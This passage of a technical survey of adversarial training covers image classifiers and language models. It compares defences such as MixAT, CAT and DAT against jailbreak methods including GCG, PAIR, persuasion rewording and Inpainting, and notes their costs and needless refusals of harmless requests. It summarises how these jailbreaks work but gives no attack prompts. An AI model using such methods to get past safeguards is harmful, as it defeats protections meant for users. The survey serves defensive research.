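| Training | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Pixel shifts | All attacks |
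|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The last column also includes a recolouring attack. The penalty helped most against pixel shifts, which were not used in training. Three repeated runs gave similar improvements. But the ℓ∞-trained network lost ten points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

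Gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than it was for feature scattering, because Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests. The ℓ∞-trained network with the penalty was about 3 to 6 points less accurate under the full set of attacks than under the cross-entropy attack alone, depending on the norm and budget. The gap for feature scattering was 28 points.

Training on the test attacks usually helped more than the penalty did. A network of the same design trained on all four test attacks had 27.2% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them, compared with about 11% for the networks with the penalty. Adding the penalty to perceptual adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

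### Later bounds

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the requirement that one attack contain the other. They bound the difference between the losses under any two attacks by

M₁ · (average of d₁ + d₂) + D

where d₁ and d₂ are the greatest distances that each attack can move an input's logits from their clean values. M₁ is the loss's maximum rate of change, and D allows for sampling error. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 inputs, D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

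The theorem applies only to losses that are bounded and have no jumps. Capped cross-entropy meets both conditions, but ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded, and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary. The bound also depends on the unseen attack's distance, so a defender can't calculate the bound in advance. Penalizing the logit distance still raised accuracy against the worst of several attacks by about 5.5 points when the network was fine-tuned as new attacks appeared.

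*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that doesn't know which changes to an input are allowed but can interact with an attacker or query an attack procedure. The guarantee depends on access to the same attack that the model must resist.

Theory can be more encouraging when unseen attacks are of the same kind as those used in training but larger. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) analyses text added to the end of a prompt to make a language model ignore its safeguards. In a simplified model with linear attention, the error bound grows with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the lengths of the added text in testing and training. Resisting added text of length M therefore requires training only on lengths of the order of √M. The result doesn't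 extend to other kinds of attack.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that even a change in budget between training and testing substantially reduced the accuracy of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. A single network that shared its features across budgets was more robust.

A limit on performance can apply to many attacks without implying that a model is protected from any of them. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives such a limit for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and extends it from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, semantic and black-box attacks. The limit does not cover attackers who corrupt the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adversarial training may make a classifier more robust to small changes in its inputs and still miss a backdoor planted in the training set.

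### More varied attacks within one budget

The case for feature scattering and HAT rests partly on the idea that more diverse training attacks give broader protection. For this to hold against unseen attacks, four things must be true:

1. New attacks succeed because the training attack missed some of the model's weaknesses.
2. The added losses produce perturbations that expose those weaknesses.
3. The model can learn to resist all these perturbations together.
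4. What it learns also protects against the changes a new attack makes.

If the new attack stays within the training budget, its examples lie in S(x), which supports the fourth premise. A more varied search may find examples with losses closer to the true maximum, and training on them may make the model more robust throughout S(x). Experiments are needed to show whether a particular mix of losses does this.

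The theorem behind ensemble training is a more formal version of the argument. Tramèr and colleagues add a "discrepancy distance" to the usual bound on test error, which measures how much the future attack's examples differ from those used in training. Variety in the training examples improves the bound only if it reduces this distance. The theorem also assumes that all training examples come from fixed, pre-trained networks. HAT makes its examples on the network it is training, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

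The argument doesn't cover attacks outside the training budget. For example, an attacker could add a brief click that changes ten samples of a recording by 0.01 each, five times HAT's budget of 0.002. The click's ℓ2 size is 0.032, about an eighth of that of a full-budget HAT perturbation lasting one second at 16,000 samples per second. Yet no HAT perturbation can contain that click, whatever the mix of losses. The geometry of two norm balls doesn't help either, because an ℓ∞ ball already contains every weighted average of its points, so even for an affine classifier, adding more attacks within that ball gives no guarantee outside it.

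Training on several threat models does cover perturbations outside a single budget, but the third premise then becomes doubtful, as Tramèr and Boneh's theorem and the losses in their CIFAR-10 table show. Diversity within one budget could still help against attacks outside it by making the network's outputs less sensitive in general. The logit distances in the 2025 bound could be used to check this, by comparing how far the same ℓ2 attack moves the logits of a HAT-trained network and a PGD-trained one. The comparison should include accuracy, because a network with nearly constant outputs would also have small logit distances.

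## Experiments with language models trained on attacks

Adversarial training for language models has to teach them to refuse harmful requests, however an attacker disguises them, while still answering harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, even though no attack can get a harmful answer from it, just as a network with constant outputs is useless. In experiments since 2024, adversarial training has protected models against many attacks left out of training, but it has also made them refuse many harmless requests. In a 2026 test, a new kind of attack got past most of the protection.

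### What changes when the input is text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An image attack can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a text attack can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. A jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, may reword the whole prompt or add text to it, so the budget ε has no obvious counterpart for text.

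Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. They usually use another language model to judge the answers. Lower is better, but a low rate, like high robust accuracy, may just mean that the attack was weak.

Discrete attacks change the tokens themselves. If an attacker may add ten tokens from a list of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist single-token changes, tries them and keeps the best. At a common setting of 500 steps with 512 candidates each, one attack takes 256,000 runs of the model.

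Continuous attacks are far quicker. They make small changes to embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first turns its tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used ten gradient steps to find a small shift of the embeddings that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. This is essentially PGD aimed at a specific output. The shifted vectors rarely correspond to real tokens, so the attack usually could not be typed into a chat window, but it serves during training as a faster substitute for attacks that could.

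The containment argument of the previous section doesn't apply to this substitution, because shifting the vectors of the words in a prompt can't add words to the end of it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether continuous training protects against discrete attacks.

### A training loss with three terms

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the usual loss in 2024 for R2D2, which trains a model on GCG attacks:

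L = log P(h | x̂) − log P(r | x̂) − log P(y | u)

Here x̂ is a harmful request after the attack, h is a harmful answer to it, and r is a refusal. In the last term, u is an ordinary request and y is a useful answer to it. Training lowers the average of L, which makes h less likely and both r and y more likely.

Suppose an attacked model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1. (Real answers are long and have much lower probabilities.) The first two terms add up to −1.61 + 2.30 = 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.6, the sum falls to −4.09. The first term can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues give almost no reward for decreases beyond a cutoff.

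The third term serves the same purpose as the clean images in mixed training. However, a clean photograph of a cat and its perturbed version have the same correct label, while ordinary and attacked requests call for opposite responses. A model trained only on the first two terms is not penalized for refusing everything. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), a Llama model trained for one round with ordinary conversations complied with 75.6% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect needless refusals. When trained without those conversations, it complied with none.

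Other ways to keep a model useful include penalising changes in its answers to ordinary requests and using CAPO, a method also proposed by Xhonneux and colleagues. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because its loss compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

### Training on one type of attack

CAT, the continuous-only method of Xhonneux and colleagues, trains on perturbed embeddings and ordinary conversations. They tested it on Gemma, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Llama2-7B, and it made all five more robust on average to three kinds of discrete attack. One of these attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and it still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. When they ran CAPO on Gemma without the attack, the model gained no robustness, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

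They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' losses under continuous attacks and under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each, and only at the prompt's token positions. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

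An experiment on Llama3-8B compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that added perturbations to both the embeddings and the deeper layers. Adding the perturbations lowered the PAIR attack's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because the experiment added both types of perturbation at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers.

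### How MixAT combines two attacks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined discrete and continuous attacks in a single perturbation. Their method first rewords a harmful request with PAP, an attack that draws on 40 persuasion strategies. It then runs the ten-step continuous attack from the reworded version:

x̂ = x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, and a mixing parameter α sets how often batches contain reworded requests. At the default α = 0.5, about half of the batches contain reworded requests and the rest contain plain ones. Continuous perturbations are added in both cases. The loss is the three-term loss above, and the safe answer is always the same short refusal.

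DualAT, built for comparison, alternates between the two attacks without combining them. If requests were points on a line, with the original at 0, two rewordings at 4 and 7, and a continuous attack that could move a point by up to 1, CAT would train on the interval from −1 to 1. DualAT would add the points 4 and 7, and MixAT would add the intervals from 3 to 5 and 6 to 8. DualAT resembles Tramèr and Boneh's training on a list of image attacks, which also left out their combinations.

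MixAT combines types of change to the input, while hybrid adversarial training (HAT) combines the losses that an attack maximises within one ℓ∞ budget. All of MixAT's continuous perturbations are meant to make a given harmful answer more likely, so its results do not test feature scattering or margin losses.

### Results on six models

Dékány and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Their attacks included PAP, PAIR, GCG and jailbreaks written by people, as well as the plain requests. They also counted a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded, which is the rule that Carlini and colleagues recommend for images. The results for Zephyr-7B include two versions of LAT, which keep the model useful in different ways:

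| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG only) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| PAP only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT, penalty on changed answers | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
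| LAT, ordinary conversations | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT + GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The two discrete-only methods, R2D2 and PAP training, each protected well against their own attack and poorly against the other's. R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but PAP succeeded against it 65% of the time. The speech and image experiments showed the same pattern. For example, training on FGSM left a speaker-recognition network vulnerable to PGD. MixAT did better than either discrete-only method, although it was not trained on GCG or the human-written jailbreaks. It was not trained on PAIR either, but PAIR rewords requests as PAP does, so it is a milder test than GCG.

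On other models, MixAT had the lowest worst-case rate of the methods in the table below, but not always a low one. Each cell gives the share of requests broken by at least one attack, then the share of XSTest requests answered:

| Model | None | CAT | PAP only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
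| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | 100.0% / 92.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% / 99.2% | 95.0% / 68.8% | 100.0% / 85.2% | 52.5% / 55.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0% / 94.4% | 82.5% / 73.2% | 67.5% / 92.4% | 12.5% / 59.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a worst-case rate below 20% for MixAT, which holds for four of the six models but not for Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B. A LAT version of Llama3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released had a worst-case rate of 40.0% and answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, so it was less robust than MixAT but needlessly refused fewer requests.

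### Which parts of MixAT matter

A small share of reworded requests produced most of the gain. On Zephyr-7B, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cut the worst-case rate from 75.0% to 22.5%. For α between 0.2 and 1, the rate varied between 5.0% and 20.0% with no clear trend. DualAT was worse at nearly every setting, with rates of 47.5% at α = 0.1 and 72.5% at α = 0.2, which supports combining the attacks rather than alternating them.

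Training also protected the models better when the attacks were generated against the current model. When Dékány and colleagues instead made all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the worst-case rate rose from 15.0% to 25.0% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 55.0% on Llama3-8B. Adversarial training for images also generates new attacks against the current model for each batch.

Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix lowered GCG's success rate on Llama3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%, and the worst-case rate from 25.0% to 15.0%. It also made training take several times as long, and meant GCG was no longer a held-out attack.

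Many smaller differences in these tables could be due to chance, because each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points. Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on the same CAT model, and PAIR's success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. The worst-case rate ranged from 40% to 70%. This variation may explain why Xhonneux and colleagues reported almost the reverse of the figures above for Zephyr-7B, with PAIR succeeding on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT.

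MixAT's lead over CAT is too large to dismiss this way. MixAT also led in a test on 240 requests that left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, with a worst-case rate of 6.7% against CAT's 56.2%. However, most of the tests used models stored at reduced precision. When Dékány and colleagues trained and tested Zephyr-7B at full precision, MixAT's worst-case rate was 22.5% instead of 15.0%. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers can still defeat adversarially trained models.

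### A new source of attack prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several of these defences on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. One of their attacks, Inpainting, takes its prompts from a separate text generator that writes prompts likely to lead to a harmful answer. None of the earlier defences had trained on it. The results for Llama3-8B include their own method, DAT:

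| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT + GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. The worst-case column also counts plain requests, which succeeded 1% of the time against MixAT + GCG. Without Inpainting, that model's worst-case rate would be at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10%. Adding this new attack raised it to 77%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the same calculation gives at most 7% without Inpainting, compared with 75% when it is included.

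A low attack success rate across several attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attack unlike any of them. Adversarially trained image classifiers also generalized poorly to fog or pixel shifts.

Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data covering too few of the prompts that can elicit a harmful answer. DAT therefore trains on prompts from a diffusion language model and adds continuous perturbations to them. Its worst-case rate was 36% on Llama3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B.

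But the Inpainting attack uses the same generation technique as DAT's training prompts, so it is not an unseen attack for DAT, even though the harmful requests were new. Against GCG and PAIR on Llama3-8B, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT + GCG. A fair test of how well DAT generalises would need an attack that neither method had trained on.

Their ablations suggest that more diverse training attacks improve protection, but that variety alone is not enough. Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22% as the number of generated prompts per harmful request rose from 1 to 16. However, its success rate was higher after training on sixteen prompts that rarely elicited the harmful answer (61%) than on a single prompt that often did (54%).

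In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) instead give harder adversarial examples more weight in continuous training. This can focus training on examples the model handles badly, but it doesn't add kinds of prompt missing from the data.

### Harmless requests refused

Multiple-choice tests measure little of the harm this training does to a model's helpfulness. On all six models, MixAT changed MMLU accuracy by about two points at most but lowered the share of XSTest requests answered by 25 to 59 points. In the image experiments, PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. That drop isn't directly comparable to the one on XSTest, because XSTest deliberately collects harmless requests that a cautious model is likely to refuse.

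R2D2 is an extreme case of a model refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased more politely. Its training data consisted largely of harmful commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse command phrasing as well as harmful content. It answered 30% of 40 simple requests phrased as commands, while CAT answered 97.5%.

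R2D2's accuracy on MMLU was 56.1%, almost the same as the original model's 56.2%. But MMLU is normally run without the formatting that surrounds a user's message in a chat, and R2D2 had learned to refuse mainly within that formatting. With the chat formatting, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 55.6% for the original model.

Continuous attacks on plain requests may cause many of the refusals. Zephyr-7B answered 94.0% of XSTest requests after training on PAP alone, but only about half after CAT. In the ablation with α = 1, where every continuous perturbation starts from a reworded request, MixAT answered 93.6% and had a worst-case rate of 12.5%. Both figures look better than those at the default setting, although plain harmful requests succeeded 7.5% of the time. The α = 1 result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and three training runs at the default setting varied widely,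 answering 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%.

XSTest figures are also hard to compare across papers. The original Llama3-8B answered 98.0% of the requests in tests by Dékány and colleagues but 66.0% in those by Hu and colleagues. A test that searches for stock refusal phrases could also miss indirect refusals. According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, a Qwen model trained with DAT mostly refused flatly, while one trained with the paper's own method refused almost only indirectly.

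### Model size and training compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied whether larger models generalise better to new attacks. The researchers mostly used classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, because it is easier to tell whether an attack on a classifier has succeeded. They adversarially trained Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion.

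In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments.

How well the protection carried over depended on what was new about the attack:

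- **A weaker method.** Models of every size that had trained on GCG also became robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. Size gave no advantage.
- **A stronger method.** Training on random tokens gave little protection against GCG. Small models went from above 95% attack success to below 75%, and larger ones gained less.
- **A different position.** In training, the attack text came at the end of the prompt. When it came 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

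The first two results match those for images, where training on PGD protects against FGSM but not the other way round. The third suggests that model size helps with a modest change of threat model but not with a larger one, although Howe and colleagues used only one random seed for the test with the attack at the beginning of the prompt.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation in total. At every size, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. If a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate on the spam task by less than doubling their own. If the computation needed for the attack grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, an attacker would need only ten times as much to offset a hundredfold increase by the defender.

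The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require fewer resources than attack if the trend continues. They extrapolated from models of up to 12 billion parameters, facing the attack used in training. When the attack was new or appeared in a new position in the prompt, defenders gained even less from each doubling.

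## The cost of training and of retraining

The owner of an adversarially trained model may have to repeat the training when the model, its data or the known attacks change. Published methods range from almost the same compute as ordinary training to about twelve times as much, and those that use the least can fail completely when the perturbation budget grows.

### Passes per batch

For each batch, ordinary training runs the network on the examples (the forward pass) and then computes the gradients used to update the weights (the backward pass). Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the input. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training on K-step PGD examples therefore takes about K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch.

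Mixed training that perturbs a fraction q of each batch with a K-step attack and leaves the rest clean takes 1 + qK passes, or 6 when PGD10 perturbs half the batch. Hybrid adversarial training (HAT) takes K + 2 passes because it computes the loss on both the clean and the perturbed version of every recording.

The total also depends on the number of epochs, or runs through the training data. The last column below gives the total in epochs of ordinary training:

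| Training | Passes per batch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as run by Zhang and Wang | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD, as run by Zhang and Wang | 7 + 1 = 8 | 100 | 800 |
| Feature scattering | 1 + 1 = 2 | 200 | 400 |
| PGD10 on perturbed recordings only | 10 + 1 = 11 | 200 | 2,200 |
| HAT | 10 + 2 = 12 | 200 | 2,400 |

Feature scattering takes a quarter as much computation per epoch as its PGD baseline but half as much in total, because Zhang and Wang trained it for twice as many epochs. They found that the PGD-trained network had stabilised before 100 epochs, whereas feature scattering gained from the extra training. HAT's three-point lead, if it is real, takes only 9% more computation than PGD10 training.

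Feature scattering and HAT also need the clean logits and a transport plan for each attack step, which the count leaves out. The clean logits take one extra forward pass per batch if the program stores them, and the plan takes little compute because it involves only a small matrix.

Tuning can take far more computation. HAT has five loss weights and a confidence margin, and trying three values for each of two of these settings would take nine training runs, or 21,600 ordinary epochs. Pal and colleagues avoided these extra runs by setting all five weights to 1.

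Wen, Rios and Itti (2020) state in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training needs at least twice the memory and computation of ordinary training. Memory use doubles when a program holds the clean and perturbed examples on the processor at the same time, but a program that processes them one after the other can avoid much of the increase.

### Measured times

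In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long rather than the 8 times expected from the count. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes, two-step PGD 2,053 and seven-step PGD 5,157. Each attack step therefore added 621 minutes in both PGD runs, or 77% of the time for an ordinary run. An attack step can take less time than a weight update because it needs no gradients for the weights.

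In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured 25.4 seconds per epoch with one attack step and 104.9 with seven, which works out at 13.3 seconds for each attack step and 12.1 for the update. Applying both sets of timings to HAT suggests that it takes between 10 and 13 times as long as ordinary training, so about 12 times is a fair estimate. Pal and colleagues report no training times that could confirm it.

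For language models, *MixAT* gives times and estimated costs on H200 processors, with one processor for the two smaller models and two for the largest:

| Model | MixAT | MixAT + GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 h 05 min, $10.60 | 16 h, $80.20 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 h 40 min, $8.30 | 12 h 50 min, $64.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 h, $30.20 | 24 h 15 min, $242.70 |

Using GCG examples for a tenth of the training mix made training about eight times as expensive, even though Dékány and colleagues ran GCG for only 100 steps in training, compared with 500 in testing. R2D2, which trains on GCG alone, took 16 hours on eight older A100 processors and cost an estimated $192.

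MixAT also cost less in total than CAT, which uses only continuous attacks, because it ran for fewer updates. On the same two A100 processors, training Zephyr-7B cost $11.20 with MixAT and $20.00 with CAT. The MixAT run had 300 updates and the CAT run had 760. Combining the attacks made each update take 50% longer, at 48 seconds compared with 32 for CAT.

These figures each cover a single successful run and exclude failed runs, choosing the settings and testing afterwards. Dékány and colleagues say they used so few requests because testing requires a lot of computation.

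### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that standard adversarial training throws away useful information. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also supply the gradient for the input at little extra cost. Their "free" training uses both:

1. Run one pass on the batch with the current perturbation δ added.
2. Update the weights with their gradients.
3. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
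4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m passes, then move to the next batch, starting from the current δ.

To keep the total cost constant, the program divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a budget of 200 epochs becomes 25 visits to each batch with eight passes per visit. On CIFAR-10, this gave:

| Training | Clean | PGD100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
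| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.20% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.35% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.79% | 785 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD training and matched its accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Five repeated runs gave nearly identical results. The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet accessible to smaller groups. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors, while Shafahi and colleagues used four for about two days and reached 40% accuracy under PGD attack.

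Repeating a batch means the network sees each image on fewer separate occasions, and Shafahi and colleagues warned that it might forget one class while it trains on others. Another drawback is that the perturbation left over from one batch has no particular connection to the images in the next.

Reusing gradients is harder when clean and perturbed images need separate treatment. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply reusing gradients made its mixed training unstable, possibly because batch normalisation used different statistics when generating the attack and when training on it. Using the current batch's statistics for both made training accuracy implausibly high, because normalisation leaked information between images in the batch. Shuffling the images into different subsets prevented the leak.

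Researchers still use free training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it for all its adversarially trained models, and *SORA* (2026) included it with m = 8 in a comparison of fast methods.

Wen and colleagues also reuse gradients, but train their network on clean images only. They update some of its biases (constants added to a layer's output) using the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. They calculate that this adds 0.006% to the computation in the backward pass, and report moderate robustness on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and TinyImageNet.

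Wen and colleagues say these biases help the network classify correctly, but in the printed update rule two minus signs cancel, so the biases move in the direction that raises the loss. If the program follows that rule, the other weights have to learn to classify correctly despite the biases. The method would then be a form of adversarial training inside the network that takes little computation. The evidence for it comes from its inventors' own tests, and tests of that kind overstated the robustness of feature scattering by 24 points.

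### Fast training with one attack step

Free training takes no more compute than a long ordinary run, but ordinary training has become much shorter. Wong and colleagues took two techniques from a competition for training networks quickly. One raises the learning rate steadily and then lowers it, which reduces the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. The other does much of the arithmetic at half precision. They combined both with FGSM, started from a random point within the perturbation budget.

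The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
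| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training, but in this table PGD training is 4.6 points more robust and took almost six times as long. Their claim fits better at a lower target of 45% robust accuracy, which FGSM reached in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, PGD in 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, and free training in 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes. Counted in passes, these runs equal 30, 80 and 80 ordinary epochs, which almost exactly matches the ratio of their times.

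Most of the speed-up came from a shorter schedule and other changes to the setup, not from the weaker attack. Wong and colleagues timed the public PGD training code from Mądry's group at 4,966 minutes for 205 epochs, compared with 17.5 minutes for seven-step PGD on the short schedule. Fewer epochs account for a factor of about 20, and a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and other differences in the setup account for the remaining factor of 14. A developer who wants to save money can therefore shorten the schedule before weakening the attack.

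On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12.1 hours and free training took 52.2 hours, both on four GPUs. They were almost equally accurate under PGD (43.43% and 43.28%), but fast training was 3.5 points less accurate on clean images.

When training is this fast, testing takes more compute than training. An attack with fifty steps and ten restarts takes 500 passes per image. On 10,000 test images, that equals 100 ordinary epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, more than three times the compute of the 15-epoch FGSM run. Skipping images once an attack has succeeded on them can reduce this.

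### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such network during training. Around epoch 23, its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

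FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. If the loss along the FGSM direction rises until half the budget and then falls to a low value at the full budget, training at the full budget does not correct the errors halfway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear by comparing the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby. Agreement between the two directions collapsed at the same time as the robustness.

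Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more diverse, since plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations into the corners too. Robust accuracy was 50.64% with this restriction and 50.48% with normal PGD training. Removing this kind of diversity made no difference, which is further evidence that more varied perturbations within one budget do not necessarily help.

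They offer a simpler explanation, that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average perturbation is as long as one that changes every pixel by about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random-start version.

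In their experiments, the random start raised the largest perturbation at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some of the robustness. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD10 training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets and came close to PGD10 training, but each update takes more computation because the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients. SORA still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline to show which newer methods avoid the collapse.

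Other fast methods save attack steps by starting from earlier perturbations. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch. The drawback is the extra storage, as *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) notes. At one byte per value, the perturbations take about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10's training set and about 190 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million images at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels.

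### What extra computation buys

Three comparisons from these experiments show how much protection a more expensive training attack adds:

| Change | Cost | Result |
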